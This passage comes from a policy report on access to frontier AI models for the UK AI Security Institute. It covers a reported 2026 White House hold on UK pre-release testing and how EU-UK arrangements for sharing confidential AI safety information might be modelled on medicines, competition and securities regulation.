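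The Financial Times reported the omission about a week later. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the omission prompted fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. The British government did not complain publicly. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic.

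At that stage it could have been Anthropic's own decision. In the same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, a model that OpenAI classifies as having "critical" hacking capability, so American companies were evidently not refusing to work with the British in general.

Politico gave a different explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

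The official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. It also regarded first access as natural, "because they're American companies", and described this as its policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown weaknesses in software will find them in American government systems too, and each extra organisation with access adds a risk of leaks. But UK AISI is a government body with close ties to the intelligence services of one of America's closest allies, so the added risk was probably small. Delaying its access is also risky, because British testers might find a danger that the Americans miss. The claim of a consistent policy does not fit the record very well either, because UK AISI had tested Astra three weeks earlier. That test would fit the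 policy only if US agencies had already finished with the model or had allowed an exception.

A British official anonymously confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, then UK AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to one of the two outlets, and the White House did not reply to either.

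It is unclear how many models the request affected. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to these releases and calls it the institute's second blow that month. Stan is more cautious, repeating Politico's statement that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far" and giving Mythos 5.1 as the only example. There was no comparable public evidence that OpenAI had held back a specific model.

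### The reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026) relays in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The earlier reports had not mentioned Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the Telegraph's report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

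The next day, the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This is the closest either government has come to officially acknowledging that the US had a say in the evaluations. The announcement does not mention a request or a reversal, or name any model.

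It also leaves open whether the institute had regained access before release. By 12 October, the models released on 22 September had been on the market for almost three weeks, so anyone could test their public versions. Narayan said the same day that the institute would keep its pre-release access, which fills part of this gap (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

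| Event | What officials or companies confirmed by name | What rests on anonymous sources or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic announced that only US organisations had the model; de Zoete acknowledged the lack of access | That the White House request was the reason |
| The White House request | Nothing | Its existence, its origin in the Office of the National Cyber Director and the reasons for it |
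| The reversal | The Cabinet Office announced that tests were under way after work with the US government | That the White House changed its decision, and that Narayan's lobbying led to this |
| Access since October | Ministers said that pre-release testing would continue and later that it was continuing | Any conditions that Washington attached |

The request is well supported, although no source was named. An American official and a British official described it to different news organisations within a day, and neither government denied it. The explanation for the reversal is less well supported, because British officials had an obvious interest in crediting their minister. The US may instead have changed its position because it had completed its review.

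Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, not between two official decisions. Nobody has published the date of the request. UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, so the gap for that model lasted about six weeks if access returned in October. It is not publicly known whether the institute ever received the model.

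### Who controls the flow?

The White House could interrupt British testing without changing the memorandum, because the memorandum covers only what the institutes share with each other, and the request concerned information that companies give the British. Even a binding version of the same text would not have prevented this unless the US had also promised not to interfere with companies that wanted to work with UK AISI.

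The Commerce Department signed the memorandum and houses CAISI, but the request reportedly came from a White House office, and CAISI may have had no say in the decision. Both governments had spent two years building good relations between the two institutes' scientists, but those relations could not protect British access from officials elsewhere in Washington.

Under the memorandum, CAISI could have made up for some of the loss by sending the UK institute its own findings on the withheld models, subject to US law and CAISI's contracts with the developers. There is no public sign that it did. Sharing detailed findings on a model's hacking abilities would have conflicted with the hold's reported aim of securing American systems first.

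CAISI also depends on agreements with companies, and had updated those with Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the US government can also put pressure on American companies because it buys their products and controls their exports. After the export controls of June, a company had good reason to comply with a request from the White House. Butcher describes it as an order, while Reuters and Stan describe it as a request. No report identifies a law that would have required the companies to comply, so "request" is probably the right word, though Anthropic may have felt it had little choice.

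The British institute therefore needs companies that are willing to show it their models and an American government that is willing to let them. It could lose either one without the other. Companies might stop cooperating, for example, if UK AISI published a result that embarrassed a developer just before a share sale. The American government seems to have become unwilling in September, when neither company had publicly complained about the institute.

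Parliament could replace goodwill with a legal duty, but a British law could not remove a US export control. Some ministers think such a law could even make access worse. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The EU's experience is some evidence against this, since OpenAI and Anthropic answered the AI Office's formal questions in November and stayed in the EU market. However, the EU's market is several times larger than the UK's, and the AI Office asked for information about incidents, not for unreleased models without safeguards.

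### Does the reversal show that the relationship is robust?

There is a good case that it does. The interruption was short and ended without any public concession from the UK. The American official described a delay and an order of priority, not a ban. UK AISI has since tested OpenAI's November release, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, which required OpenAI's cooperation. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

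The US also benefits from British testing. UK AISI is larger than CAISI and, unlike CAISI, received credit from Anthropic for finding vulnerabilities in the original Mythos model. American developers can fix the vulnerabilities UK AISI finds, which makes their models safer for American users. An administration that cares mainly about cybersecurity would lose a useful and free source of expertise if it excluded UK AISI for long.

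Political differences did not prevent the reversal either. Butcher notes that Burnham had just promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards. Trump prefers to let American developers largely police themselves. If the White House had wanted to punish Britain for supporting regulation, this would have been a convenient time to keep the hold.

These arguments show that both sides value the relationship, but they do not show that the UK can rely on it for any particular model. The reversal let the companies share again but gave the institute no right to receive anything. Neither government has published terms, such as a maximum length for a US review or a promise to consult the UK government before the next hold. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

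Even a six-week delay may remove most of the value of pre-deployment testing if the company releases the model in the meantime. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to its American partners without British results, and later access could not change that decision. The British institute could still help protect British networks from the model, but it could have done that better with an early start.

Elmore's answer also illustrates how little is known about direct contact between the two governments. David Reed, a Conservative MP, had asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Elmore replied that the UK "engages regularly" with the US on AI and that UK AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. He did not say whether the two governments had discussed the pause.

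## How do regulators in other fields share confidential information across borders?

Regulators in several fields have exchanged confidential company information across borders for more than twenty years. The US medicines regulator certifies that a foreign authority can protect trade secrets before sending it any. Competition authorities usually ask a company for consent before sharing its information. Securities regulators have a common memorandum, which an authority can join only if its national law allows it to cooperate. Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, the authorities on both sides of these exchanges normally have legal powers over the companies concerned.

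### Medicines

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects medicine factories, its reports may describe a company's secret manufacturing process. The EU and the US have had confidentiality arrangements for medicines since 2003, but until 2017 the FDA removed trade secrets from inspection reports before sending them to Europe, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) told the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. The early arrangements included simple letters. In the European Commission's *DG SANCO Europe* (2005), the Commission's health department told the FDA that it would treat the agency's confidential information as confidential and consult the agency whenever a third party asked for it.

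In March 2017, the EU and the US agreed to rely on each other's medicine inspections by amending a 1998 agreement on mutual recognition, as Schwartz explains in *Another Brick in the Wall* (2017). They then needed fuller reports, since a regulator that accepts a foreign inspection instead of sending its own staff has good reason to want the whole report. That August, 14 years after their first arrangements for sharing confidential information, the European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) announced a new confidentiality commitment under which the FDA could send full reports, including trade secrets.

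Section 708(c) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets the conditions for sharing trade secrets with foreign governments. The health secretary must first certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them. According to the text on Justia, a legal database, the secretary can delegate this decision only to the head of the FDA. The foreign government must then commit in writing to protect the information unless the company permits disclosure or the US government declares a relevant public health emergency. Requiring "demonstrated" ability favours authorities with a long record over a new institute, which would have little to show. The Europeans had handled redacted reports for years by 2017.

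In 2017, the EMA and the Commission's health department (DG SANTE) signed a commitment, which the FDA publishes, on handling non-public information from the FDA. The EU bodies ask for a document, and the FDA decides whether to send it. If it does, it tells them which information is not public. If a journalist later requests the document under EU access law, the EU bodies will "in good faith rely on any appropriate exceptions" to refuse. If a court or a parliamentary inquiry demands it, they will promptly tell the FDA, unless this would harm the proceedings, and try to keep the information from becoming public.

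The AI Office could make the same promise about access requests, even though it cannot offer a foreign partner a veto.

The use restriction is strictest for trade secrets from inspections. The Europeans may use them only for civil and administrative regulation, which rules out criminal prosecutions. They also certified that they have authority to obtain such information themselves. Without this condition, a regulator could get information from a foreign partner that its own legislature never allowed it to demand.

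Originator control works through a chain of separate arrangements. The EMA and DG SANTE may share FDA information with each other, but they may pass trade secrets to a national regulator in the EU only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. Brennan (2017) had to add a clarification from the FDA to *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, explaining that the FDA must sign an arrangement with each EU country before that country can receive unredacted reports. The Europeans could continue to pass on less sensitive information in the meantime.

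Neither side intended the commitment to be legally binding. The text sets no penalty for a leak, but says that a leak "could seriously jeopardize" further contact. Losing that contact is a real threat to a regulator that depends on its partner's inspections, but it would matter less to an authority that expected to ask for only one document.

In December 2020 the EMA disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which the agency had on its servers because it was evaluating the vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online, partly altered. This is the best-known security failure in the field, though it did not involve an exchange between regulators. A promise not to disclose information does not protect it from hackers, and the 2017 commitment contains no rules on how the recipient should store what it receives.

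### Competition

Competition authorities in different countries often investigate the same merger or cartel (a secret agreement between companies to fix prices or share out markets). The EU signed its first cooperation agreement with the US in 1991, and later made similar ones with Canada, Japan and South Korea. These "first generation" agreements let the authorities tell each other about cases and coordinate their work, but not exchange confidential information. The European Commission can send its American counterparts a document it obtained using its formal powers only if the company that supplied the document grants a waiver. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012) calls this gap the agreements' "major deficiency", especially in cartel cases.

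Waivers work better for mergers than for cartel cases. Two merging companies that need approval in both Brussels and Washington gain from quick and consistent decisions, so they have a reason to let officials share information. They can limit a waiver to one case and exclude certain documents, such as legal advice. A suspected cartel member has much less reason to sign, since a document that proves its guilt in one jurisdiction may lead to a fine in another. It may still sign if it has confessed to both authorities in the hope of lower fines.

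The agreement with Switzerland was the first to fill this gap. Negotiators finished it in December 2011 after ten rounds of talks, apparently about a year after they began. The Commission's proposal says the Council gave permission to negotiate only eleven days before the talks ended, a date corrected in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing of an Agreement* (2012). The two sides signed the agreement in May 2013, according to Agence Europe's *Cooperation agreement between the EU and Switzerland* (2013). It entered into force on 1 December 2014, according to McDermott's *Cooperation Agreement Between European Union and Switzerland in Competition Matters*, so approval took about three times as long as the talks.

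The Swiss agreement lets either authority send the other evidence it already holds, without asking the company, but only if both are investigating the same or related conduct. Neither is required to share. The recipient may use the evidence only in that investigation or a related one, and may not use it to punish individuals. It may disclose the evidence in a few situations, for example when a court case requires it or when the accused companies have a right to see the file.

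The most important exception concerns companies that have cooperated voluntarily. In a leniency procedure, a cartel member confesses and provides evidence in return for a lower fine or none. The Commission and the Swiss authority cannot even discuss this information unless the company expressly agrees. The same rule protects companies that have settled a case. Fewer companies would confess to the Commission if their confessions automatically reached the Swiss authority.

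The EU could go further with Switzerland partly because the two systems were so alike. The Commission pointed to similar competition rules, investigative powers and rights of defence. Both sides also imposed fines only on companies. American courts can send people to prison for taking part in a cartel, so European companies and their managers would have more to fear from automatic sharing with US authorities.

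### The EU-UK competition agreement

The EU and the UK signed a competition agreement on 25 February 2026. The Council had authorised talks in June 2023 and the signature in November 2025 (Council of the EU, 2025). The agreement was not yet in force by April 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026). It enters into force on the first day of the second month after both sides have confirmed their approval. The EU published the text in its Official Journal on 19 October, according to InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026), which gives no starting date. The EU usually publishes an agreement together with the final decision approving it, so EU approval was probably complete or nearly complete by then.

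The EU-UK competition cooperation agreement covers the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the national competition authorities of all 27 member states. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis regards the inclusion of national authorities as new (*EU UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed*, 2026).

There is some disagreement over whether companies must still consent to sharing. The Commission said they must in *EU and UK conclude technical negotiations for a future competition cooperation agreement*, a release published by Press Club Brussels. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that authorities can also share without consent in some cases. The agreement lets authorities share whatever their domestic law allows, without consent if that law doesn't require it, but gives them no new power to share. EU law generally prevents the Commission from sending confidential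 case documents abroad without consent unless an agreement allows it, so the Commission's statement is probably right about its own files. British law is more flexible, so the CMA may be able to send the Commission some kinds of documents that the Commission could not send to the CMA.

The EU-UK competition agreement will therefore change less than one might expect of a new agreement. Since Brexit, authorities have routinely asked companies in parallel EU and UK cases to waive confidentiality, according to Freshfields' *EU UK competition cooperation agreement*. They will probably continue to do so.

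The safeguards are more detailed than those in the medicines commitment. The recipient may use shared information only to enforce competition law, unless the sender agrees to another use. It may use the information as evidence only on the subject for which the sender collected it. The sender can also add its own conditions.

Each authority also needs the sender's written approval before passing information to another domestic authority or to a competition authority in a third country. The approval must name the recipient. Third-country authorities that do not enforce competition law cannot receive the information, even with approval. The rules are looser within the EU, where the Commission and the national competition authorities may share the information with each other as far as their own laws permit.

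If someone discloses information by accident, the recipient must promptly tell the sender, and the two must discuss how to limit the harm. If either side ends the agreement, the safeguards still apply to information already shared. Officials can normally use email but may agree on a more secure channel.

### Finance

Securities regulators often need records from other countries. If someone in Paris trades on inside information through a broker in Singapore, the French regulator may need to know who owns the account. Some regulators used to rely on a complicated set of separate agreements to get such records, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. After the attacks of September 2001, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) drafted a common text, the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, and adopted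 it in May 2002.

A regulator first sends a written request explaining the suspected offence and why it needs the information. The other regulator collects the records, using its legal powers over a bank or broker if necessary, and sends them. The memorandum covers records of transactions, bank and brokerage accounts, and the people who ultimately own them. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* explains that members must ensure that bank secrecy laws do not prevent them from sharing these records.

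The requesting regulator can use the records for the purpose stated in its request, including related court proceedings, but needs the sender's consent for other uses. It must also keep the records confidential and tell the sender if someone makes a legal demand for them. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and a regulator may refuse a request that conflicts with its domestic law or national interest. But members are expected to give the "fullest assistance permissible", which is a stronger commitment than the complete discretion the FDA keeps.

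The memorandum now has 131 signatories, according to IOSCO. Exchanges of information under it rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021, Mondo Visione reports. More members and more cross-border trading would explain part of this increase. The figures do not show how many requests got a useful answer.

An applicant must first show experts from other countries that its laws let it do what the memorandum requires. In 2010, 67 jurisdictions had passed this review, and another 43 had gone through it but still had to remove legal obstacles. Some countries changed their laws to join. A-Team Insight reported that two applicants had closed gaps in their regulators' powers and passed a later review.

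IOSCO also put pressure on regulators that had not signed. Regulators must now sign to qualify for full membership, and CMS's *IOSCO* (2013) describes a decision to gradually reduce the influence of members that had not done so. IOSCO could do this because regulators already valued their membership.

Progress on more intrusive powers has been slower. In 2017 IOSCO approved an enhanced memorandum that also covers auditors' working papers, telephone and internet records, and compulsory interviews, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. By 2025 it had 30 signatories, according to figures in Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025).

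Signing a memorandum does not guarantee cooperation. China's securities regulator joined the original memorandum in 2007, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission then spent years trying to obtain audit papers on Chinese companies suspected of fraud. In 2012 it brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of large accounting firms, which argued that Chinese law barred them from handing over the papers directly.

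### How do EU bodies assess foreign secrecy rules?

EU banking law uses a stricter test than the AI Act's requirement of "adequate" confidentiality. A banking supervisor in the EU can make a cooperation agreement with a foreign supervisor only if the foreign supervisor's secrecy rules are at least equivalent to those in EU law. The European Banking Authority (EBA) assesses foreign supervisors and publishes a list of those that meet this standard.

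The EBA compares the foreign rules with EU law on four points: what counts as confidential, who has a duty of secrecy, how the supervisor may use the information, and when it may disclose it. The foreign rules can be worded differently from EU law. A country could, for instance, rely on a general law on official secrets if it gave bank data the same protection in practice. The EBA assesses individual authorities, so a positive assessment of a country's central bank does not automatically extend to its securities regulator.

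Banking law also contains a form of originator control. If a French supervisor sends information to a German one, the German supervisor needs the French supervisor's agreement before sending it outside the EU.

The Commission's published assessment of Switzerland's secrecy rules for competition cases was much shorter. The Commission was "satisfied" that the Swiss rules were comparable with the EU's and would therefore protect business secrets adequately. It did not explain how it had compared the two. Officials may have done a fuller analysis internally, but companies had no detailed public reasoning to challenge. Developers of AI models would probably want something closer to the EBA's method.

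| Model | Time taken | Is company consent needed? | Permitted use | Onward sharing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US medicines commitment | 14 years from first arrangements to trade secrets | No | Civil and administrative regulation, for inspection secrets | National regulators with their own FDA arrangement | No |
| EU-Swiss competition agreement | About 4 years from mandate to entry into force | Only for leniency and settlement information | The same or a related case | Limited cases, such as court proceedings | Yes |
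| EU-UK competition agreement | 32 months from mandate to signature | Usually, for the Commission's files | Enforcing competition law | Named authorities, with the sender's written approval | Yes, once in force |
| IOSCO memorandum | Less than a year to draft, often years to join | No | The purpose stated in the request | Generally with the sender's consent | No |

### How much of this would work for AI?

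The biggest obstacle is that UK AISI and CAISI lack the legal power to demand a developer's safety documents. The EMA could certify that it had the authority to obtain inspection secrets itself, but neither body could certify the same about safety documents. They would probably also fail IOSCO's entry test, which requires members to be able to collect records for each other. The problem therefore goes beyond whether they count as a "regulatory authority" under Article 78(5). A developer that had refused to show UK AISI a document could reasonably complain if the AI Office demanded the same document and then sent it to the institute.

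The kinds of information to be shared are also less settled in AI. An FDA inspection report or a bank record has a familiar form, and officials know roughly which parts are sensitive. AI test results have no standard form, and the details needed to interpret them may be more sensitive than the scores. The serious incident reports and model reports required under the EU's code of practice are closer to standard. An arrangement could start with one of these and add others later, as the medicines regulators did when they shared redacted reports before full ones.

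Leaked instructions for defeating a model's safeguards could also help criminals harm anyone, whereas a leaked drug manufacturing process mainly harms the company that owns it. The email rule in the EU-UK competition agreement would be unsuitable for such instructions, and the lack of storage rules in the medicines commitment would be a serious omission.

Even so, several features do not depend on both sides being regulators. Company waivers are the simplest example, because a company can let its own secrets be shared with anyone. A developer might agree to this to avoid answering the same technical questions twice. It would be less willing if the AI Office were investigating it, just as cartel suspects are less willing to grant waivers than merging companies are.

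The leniency rule may be the most useful precedent for test results, since developers give the institutes access voluntarily, just as leniency applicants volunteer information. An AI arrangement could require the developer's express agreement before an institute shared anything it had obtained voluntarily, but let the AI Office share, without that agreement, some information it had compelled developers to provide.

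A use restriction alone would give the developer less protection. Suppose UK AISI sent the AI Office a test result that showed a problem, on condition that the office did not use it as evidence for a fine. The office would still know about the problem and could use its own powers to demand similar information from the developer. The partners could forbid this too, but it would be hard to prove which document had prompted a request, and hard to justify telling a safety regulator to ignore a known danger.

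Originator control, which lets the sender decide who else receives its information, transfers more easily, especially the EU-UK agreement's requirement that the sender approve each further recipient by name. An institute could then share a finding with the AI Office without worrying that it would reach 27 national authorities. The institute would have to exclude the agreement's looser rules for sharing within the EU, which would otherwise allow the finding to be passed to those authorities.

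Some of the smaller clauses would also be useful in an AI arrangement. The EU-UK agreement remains valid if an authority changes its name or hands its functions to a successor, as long as the relevant functions continue. The US government has already renamed its institute, so without such a clause, the parties to an AI arrangement could soon disagree over whether it still applied. The duties to report accidental disclosure and to protect information after the arrangement ends would need little change.

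The US medicines statute also lifts the duty of secrecy if the government declares a public health emergency relevant to the information. An AI arrangement could have a similar exception for an imminent attack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The partners would need to decide in advance who could declare an emergency and how much the partners could then disclose. A warning to the operators of a vulnerable system might only need to describe the weakness, so the exception could leave the rest of the developer's report confidential.

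## What would it take for the EU and the UK to share confidential information on AI?

The EU and the UK could share confidential information on AI without a new treaty. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the AI Office would need a confidentiality arrangement with a British "regulatory authority" before sending such information to the UK, and UK AISI probably isn't one. British law and UK AISI's promises to developers, not Article 78(5), determine what UK AISI can send to the AI Office.

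### Existing agreements

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed trade between the EU and the UK since 2021, commits both sides to exchange information on the regulation of digital trade, including emerging technologies. This would cover a draft law but not a developer's safety report. The agreement also recognises each side's "right to regulate", as Niestadt notes in *EU-UK digital cooperation* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. According to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), EU and British leaders reviewed the agreement in 2026 and concluded that it works well apart from "certain barriers". They are therefore unlikely to reopen it to add a chapter on AI.

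Sharing personal data would cause few difficulties. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its decisions that UK law protects such data adequately, and they run until 27 December 2031. The AI Office can therefore send the UK a report containing employees' names or users' conversations without special data protection safeguards, provided the transfer serves the office's own tasks. The decisions do not cover trade secrets.

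A separate treaty, also in force since 2021, covers classified information. The recipient must protect a document as strictly as the sender would, use it only for the purpose it was sent for, and get the originator's written consent before passing it on. The treaty equates the EU's lowest classification, "restricted", with the British marking "official-sensitive", so it covers some fairly routine government documents.

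This treaty might already count as a confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5), if one agreement with a country can cover all its authorities. But the EU classifies documents to protect its own interests and those of its member states, not the interests of companies. Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards might qualify for classification because criminals could use them against European targets, but most of a developer's model report would not.

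The EU and the UK also agreed a Security and Defence Partnership in May 2025, in which they promise to "exchange on issues related to emerging disruptive technologies", including international governance of AI in security, according to *UK-EU Summit*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. Officials also hold a yearly dialogue on cyber threats, which has met three times since December 2023. That dialogue would suit a general warning about models' hacking abilities, but it is held between diplomats and gives developers no assurance that their secrets will be protected.

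A UK authority could eventually gain powers under the AI Act through Northern Ireland, where some EU product rules still apply under the Windsor Framework, the region's post-Brexit settlement. The UK and the EU have begun to discuss what the act means for the framework, according to Thomas-Symonds and Šefčovič (2026), in *Joint statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee*. If they decided to apply the act's product rules in Northern Ireland, the authority enforcing them would have a good claim to count as a regulatory authority. It still would not supervise general-purpose models, because that is the Commission's job.

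The UK can also work with individual member states. It and Germany have issued the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, which appears on the website of the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce. Germany could conclude its own confidentiality arrangement with the UK under Article 78(5), but developers send their model reports to the AI Office, not to the German authorities.

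### The Ofcom arrangement

The nearest model for an AI arrangement is the one DG CONNECT signed with Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, on 13 May 2024. It helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and helps Ofcom enforce the UK's Online Safety Act. The two sides cooperate through technical dialogue, joint staff training and coordinated research, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission signs an agreement with Ofcom to guarantee application of DSA* (2024). They focus on subjects both laws cover, such as child protection, age-appropriate design and platform transparency.

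Lewis Silkin's *EU and UK regulators align on online safety* (2024), a law firm's commentary, notes that the EU and UK online safety laws differ notably in some respects, so the Commission does not require a partner to enforce a copy of EU law. Before its arrangement with Ofcom, the Commission had signed similar documents with the French and Irish media regulators, as Munch reports in *European Commission and Ofcom sign administrative arrangement* (2024).

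The full terms of the arrangement are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains rules on confidential information. In February 2026, Ofcom refused a UK Freedom of Information Act request for the text, citing the exemptions for international relations and personal data. Its reply, *Administrative arrangement with European Commission re OSA*, directs the requester to a press release and a LinkedIn post instead.

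The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom disclose information to overseas regulators on a list set by ministers, which includes the European Commission. The recipient may not use the information for another purpose or pass it on without Ofcom's consent, unless a court orders it to. An AI law could copy this provision almost word for word.

Ofcom and DG CONNECT signed their arrangement less than seven months after the Online Safety Act became law. They could move quickly because each already had a law to enforce and legal powers over the same companies. UK AISI has neither, so the Ofcom arrangement may be a poor guide to how long one on AI would take.

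### The November 2026 summit

EU and British leaders discussed AI at their second summit, in Brussels on 20 November 2026, but only in general terms. According to *FAQ*, a summary for the campaign group Best for Britain (Edwicker, 2026), their joint statement recognises "the transformative potential of artificial intelligence for the global economy". The leaders also committed to promoting the safe and responsible development and use of AI before the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

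The EU and the UK intend to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027. It could cover AI safety, digital wallets, quantum computing and "trust services" such as electronic signatures, but they have not settled how it will work (Shepherd, *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, 2026). Their joint statement also mentions "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", so neither side seems to expect the other to adopt its rules.

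Neither Edwicker nor Shepherd mentions UK AISI, the AI Office or any exchange of confidential information. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) lists separate British government explanations of the agreements on food standards, emissions trading and young people, but none on digital policy, so AI was evidently not one of the summit's main subjects.

The idea of a formal partnership predates the summit. The Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI*, published shortly before the AI Act came into force in 2024, says that joint efforts lacked "overarching political coordination" and calls for a more structured framework. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, proposed a technology partnership similar to the UK's Technology Prosperity Deal with the US (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The US deal was an odd model, since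 the US had reportedly suspended it six months earlier.

Other countries' digital partnerships with the EU suggest that the UK shouldn't expect too much from one. According to the Government of Canada, the EU's plans with Canada focus on adopting AI in fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and energy. Japan's partnership had not yet produced an arrangement on AI safety by May 2026. If the British government wants to exchange confidential information, it would do well to ask for the partnership's founding document to include a commitment to a confidentiality arrangement, with a deadline.

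### Does UK AISI meet the tests of Article 78(5)?

UK AISI would probably pass the necessity test if the AI Office wanted help interpreting part of a model report. The office would find it much harder to justify regularly sending UK AISI every model report.

Trade agreements are unlikely to be an obstacle. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement requires both sides to protect trade secrets and limits their power to demand source code from each other's companies. A controlled exchange of documents that the AI Office already holds should comply with both rules.

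The main difficulty is the institute's status, because it cannot compel developers to do anything. The best argument in its favour is that it is legally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), just as the AI Office is legally part of the Commission. DSIT's secretary of state has regulatory powers, such as the power to order telecoms companies to remove equipment made by suppliers that threaten national security. If the department is the "authority" under Article 78(5), one could argue that it is a regulatory one.

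A developer's lawyer would reply that power over telecoms equipment does not make a department a regulator of AI models. Otherwise, the word "regulatory" would exclude almost no ministry. This is probably the stronger argument, though no court has ruled on the question.

The remaining requirement is a confidentiality arrangement with adequate guarantees. The EU and the UK have not announced one, but British secrecy law is strong enough that they could probably write one.

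### Five possible routes

The times in the table are estimates, based partly on how long comparable laws and arrangements have taken.

| Route | What it would take | Likely time | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "regulatory authority" broadly | An arrangement between DG CONNECT and DSIT | 6 to 12 months | A developer could challenge an exchange in court |
| Give UK AISI legal powers | An act of Parliament, then an arrangement | 2 to 3 years | Ministers fear losing access to new models |
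| Use an existing British regulator | An arrangement with Ofcom or a financial regulator | 6 to 12 months | Covers only the regulator's own field |
| Rely on company waivers | A developer's written consent | Weeks | Companies can refuse in the most serious cases |
| Share only non-confidential material | Nothing new | None | Excludes model reports and most incident reports |

**A broad reading** would be the quickest way to let the AI Office send documents without asking developers for consent, but also the riskiest legally. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), a competition case, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must let a company object, and give it time to go to court, before sharing its business secrets with a complainant. A developer could argue that the same applies to sharing secrets with a foreign testing institute. Even if the Commission won, a case could delay the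 exchange until the information was no longer useful.

**Legislation** would settle the question of status only if it gave UK AISI or its minister real powers. A law that just described the institute's tasks would make its existence more secure but leave it a testing body. Parliament would need to add a power to demand information from developers, a penalty for refusing, a duty of secrecy and permission to share information with listed authorities abroad.

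Parliament can pass such a law fairly quickly once the government introduces it. The Data (Use and Access) Act took eight months, and the Online Safety Act, a much longer law, took 19. But the government published its first detailed plans for online safety in 2019, three years before it introduced the bill.

The UK has no comparable government bill on AI. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced them. A member of the House of Lords introduced a bill in March 2025 to create a central AI authority, but it had made no significant progress a year later, according to Niestadt. The business secretary's remark in December 2026 that a British law could cut the country off from new models suggests that the government is not in a hurry to legislate.

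**Using an existing regulator** would avoid most of the dispute over status. Ofcom is the obvious candidate because it already works with DG CONNECT and has a statutory power to share information. It could plausibly need a report on a chatbot that produces images of child abuse, but it would have no good reason to request one on a model that attacks power stations.

Ofcom could hire UK AISI as a technical adviser and show it a report for that purpose, if the AI Office agreed. This would work for individual cases within Ofcom's field. If it became a routine way of getting documents to UK AISI, a court might conclude that Ofcom was only passing them on.

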